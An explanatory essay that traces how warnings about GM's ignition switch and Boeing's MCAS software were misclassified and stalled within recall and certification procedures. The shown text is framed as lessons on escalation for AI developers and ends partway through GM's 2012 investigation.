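# How safety warnings stalled at General Motors and Boeing, and what AI developers can learn from it

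## The two defects and the routes a warning was supposed to take

The General Motors (GM) ignition switch recalls of 2014 and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 are two of the best-documented cases in which a large company had a safety warning and did not act on it in time. Since 2002, GM had sold small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position on the road, stopping the engine and disabling the airbags. Boeing had put software into the 737 MAX that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Employees at both companies had recorded doubts about the switch and the software years earlier.

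Escalation failed at both General Motors and Boeing. To escalate a safety concern is to pass it up to someone with the power to order a recall, a grounding or a halt to a release. AI developers depend on escalation too, since the people who find a hazard in a model seldom decide whether to release it. Legal exposure, meaning the risk of damages, regulatory penalties or prosecution, might encourage escalation or discourage it. To see which it did at GM and Boeing, one needs to know how the two defects worked and whom a worried engineer was supposed to tell.

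### GM's ignition switch

A small plunger and spring inside the ignition switch held the key in the "Run" position. The GM Statement of Facts, 115 paragraphs that GM admitted in 2015 and prosecutors attached to the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Verified Complaint* (2015), traces the fault to that plunger. By March 2001 the engineer in charge of the switch had specified that turning the key from "Run" to "Accessory" must take at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque (turning force), roughly the twist of a 300-gram weight hanging five centimetres from the centre of the lock. The switch fell short even of that low requirement. An early version repeatedly scored "Not OK" in the supplier's tests of 2001 and early 2002, but the engineer, who wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell", told the supplier to carry on. The part went into the Saturn Ion in 2002, the Chevrolet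 Cobalt in 2004 and several less popular models.

The ignition switch had so little resistance that ordinary contact could turn the key. Two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt in June 2005 and found that a driver's knee could switch the car off. A heavy key ring could do the same. The ring hung from a slot in the key instead of a round hole, which gave its weight more leverage.

When the switch moved out of "Run", the engine stopped and the driver lost power assistance for steering and brakes. The sensing diagnostic module, the small computer that fires the airbags, also lost power, so the fault that made a crash more likely also disabled the airbags. The Ion's module could record nothing after it lost power, but the Cobalt's recorded the position of the switch. In a number of Cobalt crashes where the airbags did not deploy, that position was "Accessory" or "Off".

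In April 2006 the same engineer approved a switch for new cars with a longer plunger, which gave it more torque. He kept the old part number, against GM practice, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without dismantling them. Cars already on the road kept the weak switch. GM announced its first recall on 7 February 2014, for about 700,000 vehicles, and by March it had recalled more than two million.

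### Thirteen, 15 or 124 deaths

Death counts for these cars differ almost tenfold because they use different criteria. The figure was 13 when GM first announced the recall (CNNMoney, 2015). By September 2015, GM acknowledged 15. It counted deaths in crashes where the switch may have caused or contributed to the failure of a frontal airbag. Under that wording, a death caused by loss of steering alone would not qualify. For example, a 29-year-old woman died in Georgia in March 2010 in a crash where her Cobalt had allegedly lost its power steering. Nobody alleged that her frontal airbag should have opened.

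The figure of 124 comes from a compensation fund that GM paid for and the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran. Autoblog (2015) reprinted the fund's final report. Feinberg accepted 124 of the 473 death claims and refused the rest. The fund did no engineering analysis of whether the switch had caused a particular crash, and it disregarded any fault by the driver. The files showed clear evidence of driver fault in 92 of the 124 accepted deaths (74%), most often speeding or not wearing a seat belt. The switch may still have contributed to those deaths, since an airbag is supposed to open whatever caused the crash.

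GM conceded 15 deaths under a narrow test, while claimants to the fund met a standard well short of proof for 124. Nobody knows the true figure. It could be higher than 124, because the fund could count only deaths for which someone applied.

### GM's route to a recall

GM had a written recall procedure, the Field Performance Evaluation process. As the GM Statement of Facts sets it out, a suspected defect was to pass through five bodies in this order:

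1. Product Investigations, a group of engineers, looked into suspected safety problems in GM's cars.
2. The Investigation Status Review, a weekly meeting, heard what they had found. The director over Product Investigations attended, along with the director of the recall process (who came from GM's quality organization) and a member of the legal department. These three decided whether the matter might be a safety defect and should go further.
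3. The Field Performance Evaluation Team gathered what GM would need to carry out a recall. It had no power to order one.
4. The Field Performance Evaluation Review Committee, working at about the same time, took a preliminary view on whether the problem was a safety defect and made a recommendation.
5. The Executive Field Action Decision Committee, made up of three vice presidents, voted. Only this committee could order a recall.

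Senior management, meaning the officers who held that power plus the chief executive and the general counsel, joined the procedure only at the last step. A company lawyer joined at the second step.

Once a problem had entered the formal process, it moved quickly. GM told its regulator in November 2013 that the average case in 2012 had taken 13 days from entry to decision, after 33 days in the previous stage. Product Investigations handed a matter over only when it had finished investigating, so an investigation that never finished could keep a defect from reaching the vice presidents indefinitely.

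The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety in the United States. Federal law requires a manufacturer to tell NHTSA about a defect within five working days of determining that it is "related to motor vehicle safety". The test is whether the car protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of death or injury in them. The manufacturer complies by filing a Defect Information Report, and people in the industry call this filing a recall. The reports tend to be dry. In its notice on the Ion and three other models, General Motors (2014) stated that it had decided a safety defect existed and that the torque of the switch "may not meet General Motors' specification".

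When the five days begin is open to argument. Read literally, the regulation counts from when the company determines that a defect is safety-related. At GM that took a vote by the three vice presidents, so putting off the vote would also put off the duty to report. Prosecutors counted from the spring of 2012, when certain GM employees knew that the switch could disable the airbags, and in 2015 GM accepted that it had missed the deadline by about 20 months. Only the company had the duty to report. No employee, not even GM's safety director, had authority to report a defect to NHTSA until the committee had decided that one existed.

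### Boeing's flight-control software

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of the A320 that the European manufacturer Airbus was offering in 2011. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), usually known as the House report, describes how Boeing decided instead to put larger engines on its existing 737, a 1960s design that sits close to the ground. The previous version's engines cleared the tarmac by 17 inches, so the larger ones had to go further forward and higher up.

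This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust could now pitch the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a steep, fast turn that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires as a test, pilots pulling back on the control column also felt the resistance slacken, although the rules call for a smooth response. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings but found that they did not fix the problem, so it turned to software.

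The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack grew too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Every 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS had no second reading to compare it with and lowered the nose. The pilots could trim the aircraft back, but MCAS would lower the nose again if the false reading continued.

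On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight MCAS forced the nose down. A third pilot in the spare cockpit seat told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain wrote up the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches. The following day a new crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. They struggled against more than 20 MCAS activations before the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to give false readings soon after the aircraft left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, the last aviation authority to do so.

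The two crashes killed 346 people, not counting a diver who died in the search for the Lion Air wreck. Blame is hard to apportion. Both aircraft had a design in which a single bad sensor reading could trigger MCAS repeatedly, but there were also doubts about the maintenance of the Lion Air plane. Indonesian investigators dismissed the photographs that the airline's mechanic offered as proof of the sensor repair, and the FAA later revoked the licence of the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the sensor. Poor maintenance at one airline does not explain both crashes.

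### Boeing's route to the regulator

The FAA must certify the design of an American airliner before the aircraft can enter service. The manufacturer has to show that the aircraft complies with the safety rules, and the FAA has to confirm that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to qualified people at the manufacturer. At Boeing these were the authorized representatives, employees who did certification work for the FAA and were supposed to put its interests before the company's.

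The arrangement left the agency thinly spread. An FAA office of some 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, oversaw about 1,500 authorized representatives at Boeing. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA was supposed to keep whatever was new or critical to safety, and in April 2015 it reserved for itself the safety analysis of the stabilizer, which covered MCAS. But in December 2016 it accepted Boeing's version of the analysis and delegated the approval back to Boeing's representatives.

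Delegation was not an obvious mistake. Aviation authorities around the world use it because manufacturers know their products best, and the FAA had relied on it for more than 50 years. American airlines had one passenger fatality from 2010 to 2018, a record the House report treats as a source of complacency. Unions representing FAA engineers objected in February 2017, a month before certification. They wrote that expecting a company with large sums at stake always to judge its own compliance correctly "contradicts human nature".

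An engineer who doubted MCAS could therefore raise the concern within the 737 MAX programme or, through an authorized representative, with the FAA. Within the programme, the concern would go up to Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, and Keith Leverkuhn, the vice president who ran the programme. Both men approved a redesign of MCAS in March 2016, so they had the power to ask for a different one. The FAA could withhold the certificate or, later, ground the aircraft. But no rule specifically required an authorized representative to pass such a concern on, and the committee's staff found several cases in which representatives raised a safety issue inside Boeing and did not tell the agency.

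GM had a strict duty to report defects, but no single employee could carry it out. Boeing had 1,500 people whose job was to act for the regulator, yet they could keep a doubt inside the company without breaking a rule.

### Who wrote the record

Much of what outsiders know about GM's delay comes from the *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), dated 29 May 2014 and usually called the Valukas report. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and its board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. He was then chairman of Jenner & Block, a law firm that already served as GM's outside counsel (Insurance Journal, 2014). The report was marked as protected by attorney-client privilege on its title page, but GM in practice gave up that privilege when it released the findings a week later.

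In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Valukas (2014) said the investigation involved interviews with more than 230 witnesses and the collection of more than 41 million documents. He left it to officials, judges and juries to decide which witnesses were credible and whether anyone was civilly or criminally culpable.

His critics objected mainly to his conclusions about GM's top management. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told him that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and left out evidence that GM's highest managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), Representative Diana DeGette complained that the report named no one in senior leadership as responsible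 for the failures. Tim Murphy, who chaired the hearing, thought the report had not settled whether GM's lawyers had knowingly withheld information in earlier lawsuits.

These complaints have some merit. In September 2015, prosecutors addressed their agreement letter with GM to Valukas and two colleagues as the company's lawyers, and listed the "swift and robust internal investigation" among their reasons for leniency. The same firm had investigated GM and then represented it. That is a good reason for caution where the report clears senior management, but little reason to doubt the many passages that embarrass GM, since a company's lawyers would be unlikely to invent them.

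The GM Statement of Facts is firmer in one respect, because GM admitted every paragraph and promised not to contradict any of them. But GM agreed to the text as part of a deal, so it contains what both sides could accept. It identifies most people only by role ("the GM Safety Attorney") and traces knowledge of the defect as far as certain supervisors and lawyers. A footnote says that the present company, formed in the 2009 bankruptcy, accepts no responsibility for what its predecessor did.

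The House report is the fullest source on Boeing. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after 18 months of work, drawing on some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Its language reflects one party's view, and the emails and meeting notes it quotes are better evidence than its conclusions. The staff were careful on the central question of motive, writing that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had judged badly. Boeing denies hiding MCAS from the FAA. The committee examined delegation only at Boeing, so its findings cannot show whether authorized representatives at other companies were any more forthcoming.

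### Four kinds of legal exposure

"Liability" is too loose a word for these cases, since the law could reach the companies and their employees in four different ways.

A company pays civil damages to people it has harmed, either after a lawsuit or to avoid one. GM's fund offered $594.5 million to 399 claimants, who gave up the right to sue if they accepted. A court may add punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, to punish the defendant, often for knowing of a danger and doing nothing. An internal warning is the first step towards a repair, but if no repair follows, the plaintiff can use it as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

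GM paid NHTSA a $35 million fine, the legal maximum, for reporting its defect late. The fine was about 0.02% of GM's revenue, which exceeded $150 billion, and Representative Jan Schakowsky called it a slap on the wrist at the June 2014 hearing. Similarly, the FAA could have sought a further $24 million from Boeing under a 2015 settlement over earlier failings, but by June 2019 it had chosen not to.

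Prosecution of the company was the largest single threat to GM. Congress has attached no criminal penalty to the five-day rule, so even a flagrant failure to report is not in itself a crime. Prosecutors instead had to charge GM with wire fraud and concealing facts from a federal agency. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges and drop them later if the company meets set terms, GM forfeited $900 million, more than 25 times the regulatory fine.

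Of the four, only prosecuting a person can lead to prison, a penalty the company cannot take on for its employee. GM's agreement with the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York protected only the company and its subsidiaries, so its engineers, lawyers and executives could still be charged. But they had no personal duty to report the defect. To convict a manager who knew about it and did not report it, prosecutors would have had to prove that the manager had personally committed some other crime, such as fraud.

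## How both defects were first classified as minor

GM's recall procedure and its duty to report to NHTSA applied only to safety defects. If engineers classified a fault as a customer nuisance, it went instead to committees that decided whether changing the cars still in production was worth the money. Boeing's engineers graded possible failures by severity, and the grade determined how much protection a system needed. At both companies the first classification was too low, and anyone who later doubted it had to get it overturned before senior management would hear of those doubts.

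### Approving a switch that failed its tests

Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of GM's ignition switch, was the first to decide that its low torque was tolerable. According to the GM Statement of Facts, the supplier told him in early 2002 that bringing the switch up to specification might strain other components inside it, cause delay and raise costs. DeGiorgio did not want to compromise the switch's electrical performance or slow the production schedule, so he accepted the low torque. On 28 March 2002 he recommended the same switch for the Cobalt.

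DeGiorgio knew that the switch fell short of the torque specification, but he may not have known what the specification was for. Representative Kathy Castor told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in June 2014 that he and two other GM engineers had said they had no idea where the figure came from. Around the time of the approval, GM staff were emailing about how the key felt to turn. Valukas explained at the same hearing that GM had wanted something like the feel of a European sports car. An engineer who thinks of turning effort as a matter of feel has little reason to connect a low reading with a crash.

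GM already had a stronger design for the switch. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) points out that GM had both a short-plunger and a long-plunger version in 2001, and that DeGiorgio quietly adopted the long one in 2006. The group complained that Valukas's team had interviewed nobody about why GM chose the short one. The reason for that choice would be the best evidence of whether GM was saving money, saving time or simply not paying attention. DeGiorgio's emails show only that he was thinking about the schedule.

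### Six inquiries into the same complaint

Customers began to report stalls almost as soon as the Ion went on sale in 2002. A Cobalt also stalled on a GM test track in 2004 when the driver's knee grazed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Joseph Taylor, the programme's quality manager, also experienced a stall in a moving car and regarded it as an inconvenience, as Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* recounts.

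The reasoning was that a driver whose engine had stopped could still steer and brake, though with more effort. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *New Details Emerge in GM Cobalt Recall*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on depositions in a lawsuit, engineering managers knew about the switch and launched the Cobalt anyway, believing that a stalled car could coast safely off the road.

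In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries into the problem over five years. All six concerned changes to new cars. The engineers had two obvious remedies, a switch that was harder to turn and a key that gave a heavy key ring less leverage. They took their proposals to GM committees that considered production changes. One of these, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, included engineers from different vehicle systems. According to the Valukas report, they were there to recognize when a problem in one part of the car affected another. In March 2005 a presentation to this committee listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

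GM closed the first inquiry that month "with no action". The engineers had concluded that each remedy would take too long, cost too much and still leave some chance of the key turning while the car was moving, and that none was "an acceptable business case". Rejecting a remedy because it would not prevent every stall makes sense only if stalls are a nuisance. If they can kill people, a remedy that prevents most of them is worth having.

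At least one person involved in the inquiry disagreed. The vehicle performance manager for the Cobalt thought the switch might be a safety problem because a driver could suddenly lose power steering and power brakes. He was not thinking of the airbags. He argued that GM should fix the switch whatever the cost, but he lost the argument. If his colleagues had classified the switch as a safety problem, the business case would not have mattered.

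A brand quality manager opened a second inquiry in May 2005, citing a customer whose ignition turned off during a drive and noting that GM was having to buy back Cobalts because of the switch. This time the engineers agreed to a modest change for 2007 models, replacing the slot in the key with a round hole for the ring. They then dropped the change, which would have cost less than a dollar a car and, as GM later admitted, would have significantly reduced the unexpected shutoffs.

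A better switch was also inexpensive. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), an analysis of 619 pages of GM and supplier documents, puts the cost of the later fix at under a dollar per switch plus $400,000 for retooling.

GM's records also contain at least one plainly wrong classification. A GM chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) lists a report of an ignition key that took little effort to turn and "may turn while driving". GM closed the report without action under a code for "part met requirements", although the switch had failed its tests. Anyone who later looked up the complaint would have been misled into thinking the part was fine.

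GM did not introduce the key with the round hole until the 2010 Cobalt. Valukas told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that GM let a delivery dispute with the key's supplier run until 2009 because it regarded the key as a matter of convenience. An engineer involved in the decision wrote that the issue had been around "since man first lumbered out of [the] sea".

### The test drive and the 430 inserts

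In the summer of 2005 the ignition switch came close to the formal recall process. A press report about a stalling Cobalt had prompted the two safety executives' test drive that June, which took place in a company parking lot, according to Insurance Journal. The drive could show whether the engine would stop, but it was a poor way to judge how dangerous that would be, because a car that stalls at low speed with nothing around it rolls to a halt.

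GM then told the public that "in rare cases" a Cobalt driver could cut the engine by bumping the key, and advised owners to take unnecessary items off their key rings. One of the two executives, the senior manager of Product Investigations, approved the statement, as did the GM lawyer who advised engineers on recalls. When a newspaper followed up, GM replied that it did not consider this a safety issue. A columnist at the Cleveland Plain Dealer thought it "pretty funny" that anyone could pretend it wasn't one.

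Product Investigations studied the complaint and took it to the weekly Investigation Status Review. According to GM's chronology, an investigation of Cobalt stalls opened on 23 June 2005 and closed on 28 June. The people at the review decided that stalling was not a safety concern, so the matter went no further towards the three vice presidents. The procedure had worked as GM designed it. Engineers had passed the problem up to the right meeting, and the people there had classified it the same way the engineers had.

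Instead, GM issued a service bulletin, which is a notice to dealers. In an earlier notice, in February 2005, it had told dealers to advise customers to lighten their key rings. This time it offered a small plastic insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole. The Cobalt's chief engineer had apparently suggested such an insert in an email of 4 May, calling it the "only real quick solution", but GM took months to supply it.

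GM told dealers to give the insert only to customers who complained, and it did not write to the other owners. It also kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin, so a dealer who searched for that word would not have found the bulletin. By 2014 about 430 customers had received an insert, roughly one for every 5,000 cars that GM eventually recalled. A safety recall would have required GM to tell every owner it could trace, so the classification kept the warning from most drivers as well as from vice presidents.

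### Why nobody asked about the airbags

The engineers who judged stalling to be a nuisance expected the driver to steer a heavy wheel to the side of the road, and didn't consider that the driver might hit a tree without a working airbag. They had most of the information they needed to recognize that risk. The dealer notice of February 2005 warned that a turned key could cause "Loss of Electrical Systems", and the module that fired the airbags was one of those systems.

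By 2001, some GM employees had understood that the airbags would be disabled if the ignition went to "Off" or "Accessory". Internal documents described how the airbag module would "drop" in those positions. But according to the GM Statement of Facts, the engineers dealing with stalls were not thinking about the effect on the module. In his Senate testimony, Valukas called it amazing that the people investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 had not understood that the airbags would fail.

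One explanation is that classifying the defect as minor discouraged people from looking for its other effects. An engineer assessing a hazard would normally ask what else fails when the power goes off, whereas one assessing an annoyance would ask how many customers complain and how much a fix costs. The committee with engineers from every system might have noticed that no one had asked what else fails, but it was considering a proposal about keys, which may not have prompted the question.

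Meanwhile, people were dying in crashes that GM knew about. In July 2004, a 37-year-old woman died in an Ion after her airbags failed to open. That November, a passenger died in another Ion whose airbags had not opened, and the driver later pleaded guilty to negligent homicide. Investigators could learn little from the two Ions' data. In July 2005, the month after the two executives' test drive, a 16-year-old girl died in Maryland in a Cobalt whose airbags did not open. This time the module had recorded the ignition switch in the "Accessory" position.

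People outside GM were the first to link the switch to the airbags' failure to deploy. In October 2006, two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin. The state trooper who examined the car wrote in February 2007 that the switch "appeared to have been in the accessory position", which had prevented the airbags from deploying. Two months later, investigators at Indiana University suggested the same explanation for the crash and cited GM's own public bulletin about keys that turned too easily.

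GM did not act on either report. Representative Morgan Griffith said at the June 2014 hearing that the trooper's report had been in the legal department's files for about six years, and that only a legal assistant had opened the file in that time. Apparently, none of the engineers who could have compared the report with the stalling complaints had seen it.

NHTSA also missed the connection. In May 2007, it sent GM an inquiry about the Wisconsin deaths, and the Center for Auto Safety found that Gay Kent, a GM safety official, replied that June. A congressional staff report, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014), criticized the agency for not exploring the link the trooper had identified. This weakens the case that GM alone was wilfully blind, but it does not make GM's failure much more excusable,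 because GM had designed the car and knew which systems lost power with the engine.

By the spring of 2007, GM could no longer defend the classification by saying that nobody knew about the airbags, but nobody reopened it. The engineers had decided in 2005 what kind of problem the switch was, and the reports of airbag failures went to different people as a separate, unexplained problem.

### How Boeing graded a failure of MCAS

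Aircraft manufacturers classify failures more formally. Under FAA rules, they work out how each system could fail and grade the effect. A "major" failure reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's work. A "hazardous" one could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and a "catastrophic" one would normally destroy the aircraft. The worse the grade, the less likely the failure must be, and the design must not allow any single fault to cause a catastrophic failure.

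Boeing graded an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and as hazardous in the more extreme manoeuvres it had originally written the software for. Neither grade prevented MCAS from relying on one angle-of-attack sensor. A grade of catastrophic would have prevented it, because a bad sensor would then have counted as a single fault that could bring down the aircraft. Boeing would have had to make the software compare both sensors or find some other protection.

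Boeing based the grades on the assumption that if MCAS pushed the nose down by mistake, the crew would recognize what was happening and begin to correct it within about four seconds. This was the usual assumption in federal guidance, and a crew that reacts that quickly can stop the stabilizer's movement before the aircraft is in serious trouble. Boeing therefore relied on the crew's quick reaction for some of the protection that a second sensor might have provided.

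Boeing had evidence against this assumption several years before the 737 MAX entered service. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The House report treats the test as one of its most important discoveries. Boeing recorded four seconds as a typical reaction time and ten seconds as a slow one, but kept the lower severity grades.

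The simulator test showed that the severity of the failure depended heavily on how quickly the pilot reacted. A pilot who responded within four seconds could manage it, but a ten-second delay could destroy the aircraft. The slow run was flown by a test pilot, and some pilots at the airlines around the world that would buy the 737 MAX would surely be slower, particularly if they had never heard of MCAS and were dealing with other alarms from the same faulty sensor. One slow run does not prove that most crews would fail, so a cautious engineer would have wanted to find out how many pilots would take ten seconds to respond.

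In 2015 a Boeing employee asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. It was, but the existing grades allowed that, so an engineer could answer truthfully and still see no need to change the design. The question and the simulator result were each much less alarming alone than together. To treat the single sensor as a defect, somebody would have had to go back to the grades and ask whether pilots would realistically respond within four seconds.

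In March 2016, Boeing then redesigned MCAS to move the stabilizer about four times as far in one activation. Flight tests had shown that the aircraft also needed help at lower speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing considered the change but decided that its earlier grades still applied, and did not repeat the full safety assessment. It did not properly examine what would happen if a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, as happened later on Lion Air flight 610.

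The House report concludes that Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without fully understanding it, and that the system did not meet Boeing's design requirements. An engineer with doubts about MCAS would have taken them to Teal. But because MCAS was graded major or hazardous, it did not call for the scrutiny he would presumably have given a system rated as able to destroy the aircraft.

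### Were the classifications reasonable?

Engineers have to rank problems. A car has some 30,000 parts, and a company that treated every complaint as an emergency would soon miss the real emergencies. Malcolm Gladwell's 2015 essay *The Engineer's Lament* is a well-known defence of this way of thinking, in which engineers weigh a fault against the ordinary risks of driving and the public later judges them by the worst outcome. The defence has some merit here, because GM's managers had experienced the stalls themselves without harm, and NHTSA agreed with GM at the time that a stall was not necessarily a safety defect.

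But even apart from the airbags, GM had good reason to know that stalling was dangerous. It had lost a federal case about stalling in 1976. According to the Center for Auto Safety, the judge reasoned that a driver whose car stops running must either abandon it in traffic or try to pull over, and that "Both situations are dangerous." In May 2004, six months before the first Cobalt inquiry, GM's recall committee decided to recall some Oldsmobile Bravadas and GMC Envoys because an electrical fault could make them stall. In its notice on those vehicles, GM warned that a crash could follow.

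The Bravada and the Envoy might not restart after stalling, whereas a Cobalt driver could in principle turn the key back. Still, the 2004 recall makes it hard to maintain that GM's engineers could not have seen stalling as dangerous. In that case, the threat of regulatory action made GM classify a stall as a safety defect. NHTSA had investigated the vehicles for more than a year and had shown GM a survey in which all 76 owners questioned considered the stalling a safety hazard. GM's committee voted for the recall six days after the agency convened a panel to decide whether to request one. GM faced no comparable pressure over the Cobalt in 2005, and the stalling kept its lower classification.

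The same threat also gave GM a reason to define safety narrowly, because once it called a fault a safety defect, it had to report the fault and would probably have to pay for a recall. While GM was deciding what to do about the Cobalt, some of its staff were trying to persuade NHTSA that stalls did not necessarily require recalls.

It is unclear whether cost shaped GM's classification. Valukas told the Senate that the engineers debated cost because they had failed to see that the defect was a safety issue. Mary Barra went further. DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* quotes her as finding no evidence in the Valukas report that any employee had traded safety for cost.

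GM had put such a trade-off in writing before. Jennings and Trautman recount in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* that a GM engineer calculated in 1973 that deaths in fuel-fed fires cost the company $2.40 per car, valuing each life at $200,000. The memo became central to a 1999 trial in which a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge later reduced. No equivalent calculation has emerged for the Cobalt, which gives Valukas some support, though few engineers would have wanted to write one down after that verdict.

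Most of the Cobalt engineers probably believed in 2004 and 2005 that stalling was only a nuisance, and cost and schedule probably made that belief easier to keep. DeGiorgio had accepted the weak switch in 2002 partly to protect the schedule. The business case then made each remedy look expensive for a problem classed as an inconvenience, and the one manager who challenged the classification was in effect asking his colleagues to spend without limit. The defect could therefore go unfixed without anyone choosing profit over lives. This defence no longer holds from 2007, when the Wisconsin reports gave GM the link it had missed.

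Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX complied with regulations. The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was also conventional, not one Boeing invented for MCAS. The House report argues that two crashes of a compliant aircraft are evidence against the regulations. Compliance is a better defence of the original classifications than of the decision to keep them, because by March 2016 Boeing had its own pilot's result, an employee's question about the sensor and a much stronger version of the software.

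Boeing also had commercial reasons to prefer a low rating. A second sensor or a new warning light would have meant more design work when the company was already racing to compete with Airbus. If MCAS had looked like an important new system, regulators might have required pilots to train for it in a simulator, and one of Boeing's design objectives was to spare its customers that expense. Its staff had discussed playing down MCAS as early as 2013. None of this proves that anyone falsified a rating. But the engineers who kept the ratings knew that a higher one could delay the aircraft and make it harder to sell, while the danger of a lower one depended on how pilots would respond.

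## Committees that agreed and nobody who decided

GM recalled the Cobalt seven years after a Wisconsin state trooper linked its airbag failures to its ignition switch. For the last two and a half of those years, a GM engineer was assigned to find out why the airbags were failing. He and his colleagues had a probable cause after seven months, but GM took another 22 months to decide on a recall. People at GM called this kind of paralysis the "GM nod" and the "GM salute." Boeing's problem with MCAS was different because a named engineer did make the decision.

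### The nod and the salute

Mary Barra described the GM nod to Valukas's investigators, according to *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014), a press account of the Valukas report. In the nod, everyone in a meeting nods in agreement to a plan, then leaves the room and does nothing about it. The GM salute came from a less senior source, whom the report calls "one witness" in a passage quoted by GM Authority (2014), a website that covers the company. The witness crossed his or her arms and pointed outwards at other people to show that the responsibility was theirs.

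Valukas applied the salute to the engineers and committees that had considered the switch in 2004 and 2005. He had tried to establish who turned the proposals down, and The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes him calling their accounts "a troubling disavowal of responsibility made possible by a proliferation of committees". NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), a notice from an association of former federal prosecutors, quotes him as saying that an "astonishing number of committees" were involved and that it was impossible to identify a decision-maker in any of them.

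In a May 2004 training presentation reproduced by Jennings and Trautman, a GM vice president for quality urged employees with a problem they could not solve to "stand in front of the train" and, if that failed, to escalate the issue to someone who could stop it. But it was hard to say who that person was for the ignition switch.

Employees also had a practical reason to treat a problem as someone else's responsibility, since doing so protected their budgets. According to a passage of the Valukas report that Jennings and Trautman quote, the people responsible for a vehicle were responsible for its costs, and if they wanted a change that affected other vehicles, they became responsible for the costs there too. The Ion, the Cobalt and several other models shared the ignition switch, so a Cobalt manager who insisted on a better one could have become responsible for the cost of changing it in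 all of them.

GM had this habit before it built the Cobalt. Ross Perot, a businessman who sat on GM's board in the 1980s, complained in 1988 that a GM employee who saw a snake would hire a consultant on snakes and then form a committee to discuss them for a couple of years.

Still, the nod and the salute are anecdotes from a handful of interviews given after the scandal broke. They show how some insiders saw the company, but cannot establish that such behavior is why GM took so long to recall these cars. The chronological record of the investigation is better evidence, and it only partly matches the anecdotes.

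### Seven months and a fish scale

In May 2007, after NHTSA had asked about airbag failures, Product Investigations put the Cobalt's airbags on the agenda of the Investigation Status Review, the weekly meeting where the recall procedure began. Nobody followed up. This is one of the clearest examples of the GM nod in the record. Around the same time, an engineer with airbag expertise began listing the crashes at his supervisors' request, but he had no authority to do more.

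He kept the list for four years. In May 2009 the airbag module's supplier told several GM employees, including a member of Product Investigations, that an ignition switch in the "Off" position was one of two possible explanations for the airbags' failure to open in a fatal crash. GM's lawyers, who were handling claims from the crashes, finally brought the engineers together on 27 July 2011. At that meeting the airbag engineer showed photographs of three of the worst crashes and pointed out how often the ignition had been in "Accessory" or "Off". The senior manager of Product Investigations had written to a colleague beforehand that the problem was "ugly" and would make for "a difficult investigation".

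He gave the investigation to one man. In August 2011 the airbag engineer passed this investigator two useful clues: the position of the ignition and the fact that the failures seemed to stop with the 2008 models. Together they were a reason to look for a change in the ignition at about that time. But by March 2012 the investigator had done little to advance the case, according to the GM Statement of Facts. He told a second meeting, on 15 March, that he needed more support from GM's electrical engineers. He suspected an electrical fault that made the module record the wrong position.

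Two weeks later he had that support, and the group went to a salvage yard to look for the electrical fault. One engineer noticed that the key of a 2006 Cobalt turned very easily. The group sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for fish scales, which anglers use to weigh a catch, and used them to measure the force needed to turn the keys of the Cobalts in the yard. An electrical engineer wrote down the unusually low readings, then searched GM's records and found the customers' complaints and the 2005 service bulletin about keys that turned too easily.

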